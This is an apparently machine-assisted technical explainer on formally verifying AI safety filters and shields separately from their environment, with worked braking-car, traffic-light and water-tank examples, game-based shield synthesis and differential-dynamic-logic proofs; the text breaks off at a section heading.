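# Verifying an AI safety filter separately from the world it operates in

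## What a safety filter is and why it is verified on its own

A safety filter is a component that checks each action an AI system proposes, then passes it on, changes it or blocks it before it takes effect. Engineers fit them to cars, aircraft and robots when nobody can guarantee that the main controller is safe, often because it uses a neural network to make decisions. In discrete models, where the system moves between distinct states, the filter is usually called a "shield". *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three designs, places the filter between the decision-making software and the physical machine, where it changes a command only when safety requires it.

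The idea is attractive because a filter can be very small. A controller may be a network with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the filter that guards it may be a single inequality. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement, works well on a single inequality but badly on the network, and worse on the network, camera and street together. This is why the filter is verified on its own, with something simpler in place of everything around it.

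### The parts and what passes between them

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) models an autonomous vehicle as a loop of four parts: a sensor, a perception component, a controller, and the dynamics, or how the vehicle moves in response to commands. The diagram below counts the dynamics as part of the environment and adds the parts that matter for a filter.

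```
      environment <-----------------------+
           |  light, radar echoes         |
           v                              |
         sensor                           |
           |  image                       |
           v                              |
  perception component                    |
           |  estimated state             |  action
           +------> predictor             |
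           |            |  forecast       |
           v            v                 |
      untrusted controller                |
           |  proposed action             |
           v                              |
     safety filter -----------------------+
           ^
           |  safe action
        fallback
```

The environment is everything outside the AI system that affects safety, including the road, the physics of braking and other drivers. A sensor such as a camera turns part of it into data. The perception component, usually a neural network, uses the data to estimate the present state, such as an obstacle 55 m ahead and a vehicle speed of 20 m/s. Some systems also have a predictor, which forecasts what the environment will do next or what an action will cause. The untrusted controller uses this information to propose an action. It is called untrusted because the proof relies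 on no assumptions about it, though it may be excellent. The filter also reads the estimate and any forecast (the drawing omits these two arrows). It then either lets the proposal through or switches to the fallback, which is a simple action or controller such as full braking.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a filter as a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it. The system stays safe if it starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely, and if the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's check while the fallback always passes it. Some filters intervene by switching to the fallback, which interferes least often but can make the machine jerk back and forth at the edge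 of the safe region. Others compute the safe action closest to the one the controller wanted, which makes the motion smoother.

In the diagram, the controller and the filter depend on the same perception component. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models of the world, warns that a filter that shares the planner's corrupted camera stream can fail along with the planner. The filter protects against bad decisions but has no protection of its own against bad information.

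### Runs, properties and loops

A run is one sequence of states and actions that the system goes through from the start onward. A property divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Verification means showing that every possible run is acceptable, which sampling cannot do when there are infinitely many runs.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the car touching an obstacle. Any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. No finite stretch of driving can refute it, since the car might still arrive. With a deadline, as in "the car arrives within an hour", the requirement becomes a safety property, because it is violated once an hour passes without the car arriving. Safety filters mostly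 enforce safety properties, and a filter can satisfy "the car never touches the obstacle" by keeping the car parked forever.

The other distinction is how much of the diagram an analysis covers. An open-loop analysis covers one input and one output, such as whether the network still detects a stop sign after small changes to a photograph's pixels. A closed-loop analysis follows the system as it runs, with each action changing what the camera records next. Collisions happen in the closed loop, where an error that looks negligible in one photograph can matter a great deal if it recurs twenty times a second, always in the same direction.

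### Why the whole system is out of reach

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) list three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise statement of the property to verify. Learned components complicate all three.

Verification means proving that a system meets a specification, and a specification is hard to write for a learned perception module. Seshia and colleagues ask what it would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows how an attempt becomes circular: a pedestrian can be defined by legs, a torso, arms and a head, but each of those then needs a definition in terms of pixels. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues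 say that specifications make ultra-high reliability possible in conventional software and hardware, and that learned models are unlikely to match it. A requirement for the whole vehicle is much easier to write. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" takes one line and does not refer to a neural network, so Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of the learned part.

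A proof about the whole vehicle has to include the camera, and no equation relates the world to a camera image. The image of a stopped car 5 m ahead depends on the car's paint, the weather, the sun and whatever else is on the road. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems with the help of simulators, points out that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. It adds that anyone who could read the number and position of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the perception problem.

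Network size also makes verification difficult. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The largest network among the year's benchmarks has 138 million parameters and is checked for an open-loop, local property, namely whether changes to some or all of the pixels of particular images can make it misclassify them. The collision-detection networks on the same list have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Perception networks can have billions of parameters, which Mitra and colleagues say rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art ones.

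Verifying a network together with the system it controls is harder still. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best solvers for this closed-loop problem do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications. One standard test problem for these solvers, a cruise controller following a braking car, uses a network with layers of 20 units and covers five seconds of driving.

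In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and every 0.05 s a network chooses the braking force from a camera image. Since they had no equation for the camera, they trained a second network to generate an image for any given distance, and verified the braking system against those images. They divided all combinations of distance (up to 60 m) and speed (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. In simulation, they found collisions from 3,463 cells. With their best proof method, they showed that 2,669 were safe. The remaining 3,868 stayed undecided, more because of the method than because of the car. When they let the controller act only five times a second, braking got slightly worse, yet the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because the analysis accumulated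 less error. Two years later, Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of the 3,868 undecided cells, which left 2,752.

One way they did so required no analysis of the network. The controller cannot command less than zero braking, and the car loses some speed at every step whatever the controller commands, so a cell is safe whenever the gap exceeds the distance the car would cover under the weakest possible braking. This argument replaces a complicated controller with its worst case. The same substitution makes a filter provable. Even a complete result would have covered only the generated images, and Cai and colleagues say that safety with those images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

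Road testing does not provide the missing evidence of safety either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving and sets a target a thousand times lower. Showing statistically that a car meets that target would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

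### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

The paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also gives a formula for the distance a car must keep from the car in front, and the formula is simple enough to use in a complete proof. It assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds and only then brakes. If the front car's speed is zero, the formula describes a car approaching a stationary obstacle.

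Let the car travel at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s², its brakes deliver at least B = 5 m/s², and the filter makes one decision every T = 0.5 s. The filter allows full acceleration only if

gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

and otherwise it brakes. The first two terms are the distance the car covers in half a second of full acceleration, 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m. By then its speed is 21 m/s, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed, 441/10 = 44.1 m. The threshold is therefore 54.35 m. Above it, the controller may do its worst for half a second and the brakes will still be enough at the next decision. The half-second belongs in the formula because no real car responds instantly; *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the same driving rules, notes that without a response time nobody could carry out the strategy.

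Suppose the gap is 50 m. If the car brakes now, it stops after 40 m. If it accelerates first, it then needs 44.1 m to stop but has only 39.75 m left, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. The filter therefore brakes. It also brakes at 52 m, where the car could have held its speed for another half-second and still stopped 2 m short of the obstacle. A filter with only two options is sometimes more cautious than necessary, which reduces comfort and adds time but does not make the car less safe. At 35 m and 20 m/s, the car has not hit anything, but braking at 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. The filter therefore has to keep the car in states from which the fallback still works, which are only some of the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

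The rule depends on a good deal that does not appear in the inequality:

- The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² on this road, today, from the moment of the command until the car stands still. The engine never delivers more than 2 m/s², even downhill.
- The obstacle stays where it is. It does not roll towards the car, and nothing else enters the gap.
- The measured gap and speed are the true ones, and the gap runs from the front bumper to the nearest point of the obstacle.
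- A decision really does come every half-second, on current measurements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, point out that the world keeps changing while a machine senses and computes, so that a target can be out of date before the machine acts on it.
- The car starts with enough room to stop, its software evaluates the inequality correctly, and no command reaches the engine or the brakes except through the filter.

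A wet road can violate these conditions. Suppose the brakes manage only 4 m/s², while the filter assumes that B is 5, and the gap is 55 m. The filter permits acceleration because the gap exceeds the required 54.35 m. Half a second later, the car is moving at 21 m/s with 44.75 m left. The filter brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a model in which B is 5, and on this road B was 4. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), an account of one of the main proof methods for computer-controlled machines, explains that such a proof covers the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds that any model deviates from the real system at least to some extent.

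### Dividing the work

Separate verification splits the problem along this line. The first job is to prove the filter against stand-ins, simplified models that replace the real components. In the braking example, the stand-in for the controller may propose anything, the one for the brakes may deliver any deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and the one for perception returns the true gap and speed. This leaves a problem with two variables that a person can solve on paper. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which applies a proof tool for machines of this sort, explains that one proof about the range of permitted behaviour covers a whole family of controllers.

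The second job is to justify each stand-in by showing that the real component stays within the limits assumed in the proof. Track tests on wet and dry surfaces can support the braking figure, and an analysis of the software's running time can support the half-second. Perception is harder to justify. Mitra and colleagues describe the same division of work for it: proving the system safe on the assumption that the estimate stays within certain bounds of the truth, then using data to check the network against those bounds. A new controller needs no new proof as long as its commands still go through the filter. A new camera requires checking again that the measured gap stays within its limits, but the arithmetic doesn't change.

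Deciding how much freedom to give a stand-in takes judgement. If it has too little, the real component will eventually do something the stand-in doesn't allow, as the wet brakes did. Too much freedom makes the proof fail on events that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues expect that in rush-hour city traffic, such false alarms could make verification useless in practice.

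## Replacing the world with a stand-in that may do anything within limits

A proof about a stand-in applies to the real system only if the stand-in can do everything the real component can do. Such a stand-in is called an over-approximation, and it may also do things the real component never does. The car example already used one for the brakes. It can produce any deceleration of at least 5 m/s², varying from moment to moment, and it doesn't model the tyres, brake temperature or road surface. If the real brakes' deceleration never drops below 5 m/s² during a stop, the stand-in can produce the same deceleration curve, so the proof covers that stop.

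Modellers express this freedom as nondeterminism. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, a model assigns a variable an arbitrary value and discards any run in which that value falls outside a stated limit. The values have no probabilities attached, and the proof must hold for every value within the limit. This can make a model shorter as well as more general. For example, a robot must keep clear of the nearest obstacle, which a program would have to find by looping over all obstacles. The model instead uses an arbitrary point as the obstacle, and a proof that holds for any point also holds for the nearest one.

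### Matching each real step

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, state exactly when a safety proof carries over from a stand-in to the real environment. They split a state of the environment into visible values p, such as the gap and the speed, and hidden values h, such as how wet the road is. The stand-in has the same visible values but its own hidden values m, usually far fewer. A simulation relation pairs real states with stand-in states so that:

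- partners have the same visible values;
- every state in which the real environment can start has a partner in which the stand-in can start;
- if the real environment can respond to a command by moving to (h′, p′), then from the partner state the stand-in can respond to the same command by moving to some (m′, p′), and the new states are partners again.

Suppose the software, meaning the filter together with the controller, never reaches a collision when it runs with the stand-in. We can then prove by induction on the number of steps that it never reaches one in the real environment. The induction shows that for every situation the real system can reach after n steps, the system with the stand-in can reach a matching one, with the same visible values, last command and software memory.

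For n = 0 this holds because the starting states match. Suppose it holds after n steps. If the software moves next, it reads only the visible values and its own memory, which are the same on both sides, so it can make the same move with the stand-in. If the environment moves next, the stand-in has a matching move. Either way, the claim holds after n + 1 steps. If the real system could reach a collision, it would do so after finitely many steps, and the stand-in could then reach a situation with the same visible values, which would also be a collision. That contradicts the assumption that no collision can occur with the stand-in, so the real system never collides. The argument assumes that the software reads the true values of p, which a camera and a neural network do not guarantee.

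The remaining step is to prove the stand-in safe, usually with an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every possible step. For the braking car, the invariant is that the gap exceeds v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to stop. Braking preserves this invariant because the gap never shrinks faster than the stopping distance. The filter's threshold of 54.35 m ensures that acceleration preserves it too.

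The same logic connects a model to the code that implements it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the driving rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with nondeterministic choices, proves that the model has no collisions, and narrows it down to a Python program. Every run of the program is a run of the model, so the safety proof also covers the program. For the same reason, if a program derived from an unproved model causes a collision in testing, the model allows that collision too.

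### What does not carry over

Every real step must match a step in the stand-in, but the stand-in may also take steps that match nothing real. A proof that something never happens in the stand-in therefore also holds for the real world, but proofs of other kinds of claims may not.

A simulation relation doesn't guarantee that liveness properties, such as the car eventually reaching its destination, carry over from the stand-in to the real world. A car whose engine has died takes no further steps, so the stand-in has nothing left to match, and the relation holds even if every run of the stand-in reaches the destination. In practice, a liveness proof usually fails earlier, on the stand-in itself, because an obstacle that can move freely can also block the way. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* points out that an unrestricted obstacle could block the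 robot's path, wait for it to plan another, and then move to block that one. The paper's proof that the robot can cross an intersection therefore requires the obstacle to keep a minimum speed, so that it can't stop in the middle.

Claims that a good outcome is possible fail for a different reason, which is that the outcome may depend on a move only the stand-in can make. The same robot proofs require that a robot, when it stops, leave an approaching obstacle enough room to stop too. The simple stand-in for the obstacle could change speed instantly, so it could always avoid a collision by stopping, which made the requirement trivially true and useless. In the revised version, the obstacle changes speed only by accelerating and braking, and the gap the robot must keep also allows for the obstacle's reaction time and stopping distance. A stand-in used to prove that something is possible must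 do no more than the real thing can, whereas a safety proof needs a stand-in that can do at least as much.

A nondeterministic stand-in also cannot support a statement about how often something happens, because it treats a skid that occurs once in ten years the same as one that occurs every morning. The robot proofs treat sensor error this way, as an interval around the true position with no assumption about where in the interval the readings fall. An engineer may choose the limits from statistics, for example by setting the obstacle's maximum speed from an interval of two standard deviations. The theorem still holds for obstacles within the limit, but some real obstacles will exceed it, so the guarantee becomes a probability of safety. Calculating that probability over a long run requires probabilistic methods.

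### The filter against an adversary

Proving a filter safe against every move of the stand-in is the same as proving it safe against an opponent who chooses those moves to try to cause a violation. Verification then becomes a two-player game, and computer scientists had algorithms for such games well before anyone applied them to filters.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to hardware, using the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be too complex to verify, since it can depend on other lights, sensors, pedestrians' buttons and the weather. The shield therefore enforces only three rules: the two roads never both have green; both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches; and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. It enforces these rules for any controller,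 so it can be built without examining the controller. It also changes the lights as little as possible, because a shield that kept both roads at red would satisfy all three rules but stop the traffic.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. They model the environment as a coarse stand-in with finitely many states and solve a safety game on it. In each round, the environment moves and then the system moves, and the system wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. It can be smaller than the set of safe states. For example, at 35 m and 20 m/s, the braking car had not hit anything but could no longer guarantee that it would avoid a crash.

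The standard way to compute the winning region is to start with every safe state and throw out the hopeless ones:

1. Let W₀ be the set of all states that are not violations.
2. Let Wᵢ₊₁ contain each state of Wᵢ that has at least one action after which every possible move of the adversary leads to a state in Wᵢ.
3. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The result is a fixed point, meaning another round would leave it unchanged. The procedure must end if there are finitely many states, because every round except the last removes at least one.

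A crude version of the braking car is small enough to solve by hand. The gap to a stationary obstacle is one, two or three cells, and the car is slow or fast, which makes six states. A gap of zero is a collision. A car that has stopped stays stopped and counts as safe. The filter picks an action, and the adversary then chooses how well the tyres grip. Grip affects only braking.

| Speed | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
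|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | moves 0 or 1 cells, then stands still | moves 1 cell, stays slow | moves 1 cell, becomes fast |
| Fast | moves 1 or 2 cells, then is slow | moves 2 cells, stays fast | not available |

Round 1 removes the states from which every action risks an immediate collision. With a gap of one, a slow car may slide one cell while braking, and a fast car moves at least one cell whatever it does. With a gap of two, a fast car may move two cells while braking and always moves two if it holds its speed.

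Round 2 removes the state in which the car is fast with a gap of three. No action from this state causes an immediate collision, but holding speed leaves the car fast with a gap of one, and braking may leave it slow with a gap of one. Round 1 removed both of those states. Round 3 removes nothing, because a slow car with a gap of two or three can always brake to a halt in time.

| | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 |
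|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | out in round 1 | stays | stays |
| Fast | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | out in round 2 |

In each surviving state, the shield allows every action that is sure to leave the car in a surviving state or at a standstill. A slow car with a gap of three may brake or hold its speed, since holding leaves it slow with a gap of two. It cannot accelerate, since that would leave it fast with a gap of two. A slow car with a gap of two may only brake. The shield never runs out of allowed actions, because a state without one would not have survived. If the car starts fast with a gap of three, the shield can guarantee nothing, because the adversary wins by letting the tyres slide twice.

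*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this rule the maximally permissive winning strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the stand-in and with everything observed so far, the action creates a chance of a violation that no later behaviour can remove. The shield can either give the controller a list of allowed actions in advance or check the controller's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary.

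The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. The stand-in omits the heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The learning agent can discover that relationship within the limits the shield sets.

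Judging every action in every state in advance takes a lot of computing time and memory for larger models, and looking up the answers slows the running system. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead analyse only the states that the system could reach in the near future, and do so while it runs. They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the second snake makes the number of states very large.

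### The price of a free adversary

The full-size braking car shows the drawback of a very general stand-in. Its obstacle has stood still so far, but suppose the adversary may put one a metre in front of the car at any moment. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so no filter can prevent a collision. The winning region shrinks to states in which the car is crawling or standing still. This stand-in certainly over-approximates a real street, but it allows too much to be useful for driving.

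A weaker adversary leaves something to prove. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, obstacles may change direction and speed as they like, but they must move continuously and stay below a known maximum speed V. Let V be 2 m/s, about the pace of a brisk walk. In the worst case the car accelerates for 0.5 s, reaches 21 m/s and then brakes for 21/5 = 4.2 s. It takes 4.7 s to stop, and the obstacle may come towards it the whole time. The filter therefore has to add 2 × 4.7 = 9.4 m to the required gap:

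54.35 + 9.4 = 63.75 m

The guarantee also gets weaker. The obstacle can still run into the car after it has stopped, and no filter on the car can prevent that. We can therefore prove only that there will be no collision while the car is moving, which roboticists call passive safety. Passive safety allows the car to stop in a bad place, such as the path of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time, so the robot proofs also cover the stricter requirement about leaving room.

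An extra 9.4 m is tolerable for a car on an open road, but indoors, giving obstacles the same freedom to move can bring a robot to a halt. The robot study calculates top speeds for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 s. In a corridor with 1.25 m to the nearest obstacle, it may drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still but only 0.77 m/s if they may move at up to 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, its speed falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. A more powerful robot, with accelerations of 2 m/s² and decisions every 0.1 s, may go through the doorway at 0.63 m/s if obstacles stand still but cannot go through at all if they may move at 2 m/s.

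Road traffic has much faster obstacles than that, so some proposals limit the adversary by blame as well as by physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their driving rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because the rules guarantee only that the car will never cause an accident. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no road user can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. It describes a related method that calculates everywhere other road users could go, leaving out behaviour for which they alone would be to blame. With either approach, the car can move with the traffic and still be guaranteed not to cause a collision in the next second or two. The guarantee does not cover collisions that others cause, such as when a driver runs a red light and hits the side of the car.

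### False alarms

Impossible moves by the adversary can make a proof fail and can also lead a shield to block a harmless action. In one state of the water tank, the shield forbids closing the valve because the level could fall too far before the valve is allowed to open again. The level might also stay where it is, but the shield has to allow for everything the stand-in permits.

The robot proofs are overly cautious for several reasons. They use one speed limit for all obstacles, so the robot must treat a wall as if it could move. An obstacle close behind the robot can force it to stop, even though driving on would take it further away. To simplify the arithmetic, the proofs also use the larger of the distances along two axes instead of the true distance, which can require the robot to keep up to √2 times the distance needed. More detailed models remove much of this excess caution by giving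 each obstacle its own speed limit or by making the robot responsible only for what it can see.

How much a shield restricts an agent depends heavily on the setting. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested classical shields, which block any action that has a chance of leading to harm. In a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, the shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that pursued its goal without regard to safety. Without a shield, that agent reached the pit with a probability of 12.5%. In a model of battery management, the shield allowed 98% of the actions of an agent trained to be careful. Heck and colleagues note that a classical shield is nevertheless the most permissive one that keeps the risk at exactly zero. They also prove that once some risk is acceptable, a shield that is both safe and maximally permissive may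 not exist.

The usual way to remove a false alarm is to check whether the adversary's winning moves could really happen, and forbid them if they could not. In the six-state example, a fast car with a gap of three lost because its tyres could slide twice in a row. If engineers can show that the road has at most one icy patch, the adversary gets only one slide and the state becomes safe. The car may slide to a gap of one, but it then stops on its next braking step. The stand-in now has to record whether the slide has happened, which doubles the number of states. The safety proof also now assumes at most one icy patch, so it does not apply to a road with two.

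### Proofs that hold because nothing can happen

Restrictions on the adversary can also be too strict. Suppose a modeller limits the obstacle's speed to at most 2 m/s and, by mistake, also requires it to be at least 3 m/s. No speed meets both limits, so the model has no runs. The statement "every run is free of collisions" is then vacuously true, meaning that it is true only because there are no runs. A proof tool will accept it for the braking filter, and also for a filter that always accelerates.

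The game has the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues count every play in which the environment does something outside the stand-in as a win for the system. Such plays end in what they call the "paradise state". This is reasonable because a shield need only work in environments that fit the stand-in. But every restriction on the stand-in adds more ways to reach this state, after which the shield may allow anything. For example, if the tank's inflow exceeds 2 litres per second, the shield no longer has to prevent an overflow.

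Partly vacuous proofs are harder to notice than empty ones. If obstacles in the stand-in never come closer than 100 m, the stand-in still has many runs, and a car at 20 m/s can be proved safe throughout them even if the filter never brakes. The proof is valid, and the problem appears only when someone tries to build the simulation relation and finds that nothing in the stand-in corresponds to a pedestrian stepping out 30 m away.

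Several checks can expose the problem earlier. If the proof still succeeds after someone removes the filter, it never depended on the filter. Recorded or simulated runs can show whether the stand-in permits what occurs in them. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model and uses them to measure how well the model and a simulation agree. Proving that the system can do something useful also helps. The robot study proves that a robot can reach a waypoint on a straight lane if the target area is large enough for it to stop in, and that it can do so before a deadline if the deadline also leaves enough time. Neither proof would succeed for a robot that was safe only because it could not move.

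## Proving the filter for any controller, and fitting a learned controller to the proof

The six-state shield came from going through the states one at a time. A real car's gap and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed and the proof has to work with formulas. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is one language for such proofs. It combines program steps, which describe the controller's decisions, with differential equations, which describe how the car moves between decisions. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) teaches dL through a series of car models and a tool that helps construct the proofs.

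### Any value, then a test

Programs in dL consist of a few kinds of steps:

- `a := *` gives a any value at all.
- `?F` checks condition F and discards the run if F is false.
- `α ∪ β` runs either α or β.
- `α*` repeats α any number of times, including zero.
- `{x′ = f & F}` lets x change according to a differential equation for any length of time, as long as F stays true.

The formula `[α] P` means that P holds after every run of α.

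The model represents an untrusted controller as two steps, first choosing any control value and then testing whether it is allowed. The proof can ignore runs that fail the test because the filter will stop forbidden choices from taking effect. This kind of model is called a control envelope. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) defines an envelope as a relation between states and control inputs such that every controller that stays within it keeps the system safe.

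In the envelope for the braking car, a is the acceleration, v is the speed and t is a clock. As before, A = 2 m/s² is the greatest acceleration, B = 5 m/s² is the deceleration under full braking and T = 0.5 s is the longest time between decisions. The margin is gap − v²/(2B), the distance that would remain in front of the car if it braked fully from now on. The distance s is how far the car travels at acceleration a in the next T seconds, or until it stops if that comes sooner.

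```
( ( a := -B  ∪  ( a := * ; ?( -B ≤ a ≤ A  and  margin > (1 + a/B)·s ) ) ) ;
  t := 0 ;
  { gap′ = -v,  v′ = a,  t′ = 1   &   v ≥ 0  and  t ≤ T } )*
```

The first line lets the controller brake fully or choose any other acceleration that passes the test. The last line moves the car for at most half a second before the next decision. The motion may stop earlier, so the proof also covers a filter that decides more often. The star at the end lets these steps repeat any number of times, so the proof holds for a drive of any length.

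The claim to prove is that if the car starts with a positive margin and v ≥ 0, then the gap is positive after every run. The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that each round of the loop preserves. Here the invariant is margin > 0, which is the condition from the last section that the gap exceeds the stopping distance. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start, by assumption.
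2. It rules out a collision, because a gap larger than v²/(2B) is larger than zero.
3. One round preserves it. The gap shrinks at rate v, and v²/(2B) changes at rate va/B, so the margin shrinks at rate v(1 + a/B). Each metre travelled at acceleration a therefore costs 1 + a/B metres of margin. Full braking costs nothing, since a = −B. Any other choice costs at most (1 + a/B)·s in one round, and the test admits it only if the margin is larger than that.

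By induction, the margin is positive after any number of rounds. It is also positive throughout each round, because the motion may stop at any moment, so every moment is the end of some run.

At 20 m/s, full acceleration reduces the margin by 1.4 m for each metre travelled. The car covers 10.25 m in half a second, so the margin shrinks by 14.35 m. Adding the 40 m stopping distance gives the filter's old threshold of 54.35 m. The envelope is more permissive than the old filter, which had to brake at a gap of 52 m. The margin at that gap is 12 m, and holding the speed uses 10 m of it, so the envelope allows the car to hold its speed or accelerate at up to about 0.93 m/s².

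Full braking has no test attached, so the controller always has at least one permitted action. If every action had a test, all the tests might fail in some states. The proof would then exclude all runs from those states and succeed vacuously.

The invariant here comes from simple physics, but for other machines it can be hard to find. *CESAR* (2023) presents a method for automatically computing an envelope, which consists of an invariant and a condition for each action. The paper also proves that a larger invariant gives a more permissive envelope.

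### Turning the envelope into a run-time check

The proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, but it doesn't show that the real controller does. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive a check for this from the envelope. Each time the controller proposes an action, the check tests whether the envelope allows that action in the current state. In dL, the condition is that at least one run of the control part leads from the current state to one with the proposed acceleration.

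A theorem prover works through the program step by step until only arithmetic is left. If a⁺ is the proposed acceleration and s⁺ the distance the car would cover with it, the result for the car is:

a⁺ = −B, or (−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and margin > (1 + a⁺/B)·s⁺)

The step "choose any value" has disappeared because one of the possible values is always a⁺. For a controller this short, the derivation mostly copies out the test. In longer models, with several branches and intermediate variables, it is easy to make mistakes when copying by hand. ModelPlex produces the formula automatically, with a proof that it is correct.

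This formula, together with the fallback, is the safety filter. Suppose again that the gap is 52 m and the speed is 20 m/s. The filter allows a proposed acceleration of 0.9 m/s². A proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² would use 12.15 m of margin when only 12 m is available, so the filter brakes instead.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tried the resulting controllers and monitors on commodity robots. It does not prove that the physical model matches the world, but leaves monitors to check this at run time.

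### Proving that a network stays inside the envelope

A run-time check corrects the network every time it makes a mistake. If the network is small enough, we can instead prove before the car ever drives that it makes none. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method for this called VerSAILLE. It has four steps:

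1. Prove an envelope safe in dL, which yields an invariant, and derive the ModelPlex formula from it.
2. Combine the two into a requirement on the network: for every state that satisfies the invariant, the action the network chooses must satisfy the formula. In short, the invariant implies an allowed action.
3. Ask a neural network verifier to look for an exception, meaning a state that satisfies the invariant and for which the network's action fails the formula.
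4. If the verifier proves that no exception exists, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

For the braking car, the network must output at most about 0.93 m/s² at 52 m and 20 m/s. Any output is allowed at 35 m and 20 m/s, because this state violates the invariant and a car that starts with a positive margin will never reach it.

To make the fourth step rigorous, Teuber and colleagues write the network itself as a dL program, which assigns an arbitrary value to the output and then tests that the network computes that value. This program replaces the envelope's control part. The proof is another induction. If the invariant holds now, the network's action satisfies the formula, so the envelope could have chosen it too. The car then moves to a state that the envelope could also have reached, so the invariant still holds.

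The verifier only has to analyse a single decision, because the proof about the envelope already covers the motion. Tools that analyse the network and the motion together have to follow both through time, and in the emergency-braking study by Cai and colleagues, the accumulated error left many cases undecided. Such tools also cover only a fixed period. Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still define safety over a set number of time steps.

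The requirement contains squares, such as v², but standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic. It encloses each curve between straight lines, cuts the input space into pieces, and gives each piece to a standard verifier as a linear problem. The enclosure is slightly too loose, so some of the exceptions the verifier finds may be false. Mosaic checks each one exactly, which is feasible because the networks are piecewise linear, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula in the region around an exception. The method is complete as well as sound, so any exception it reports is real.

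### What the three case studies found

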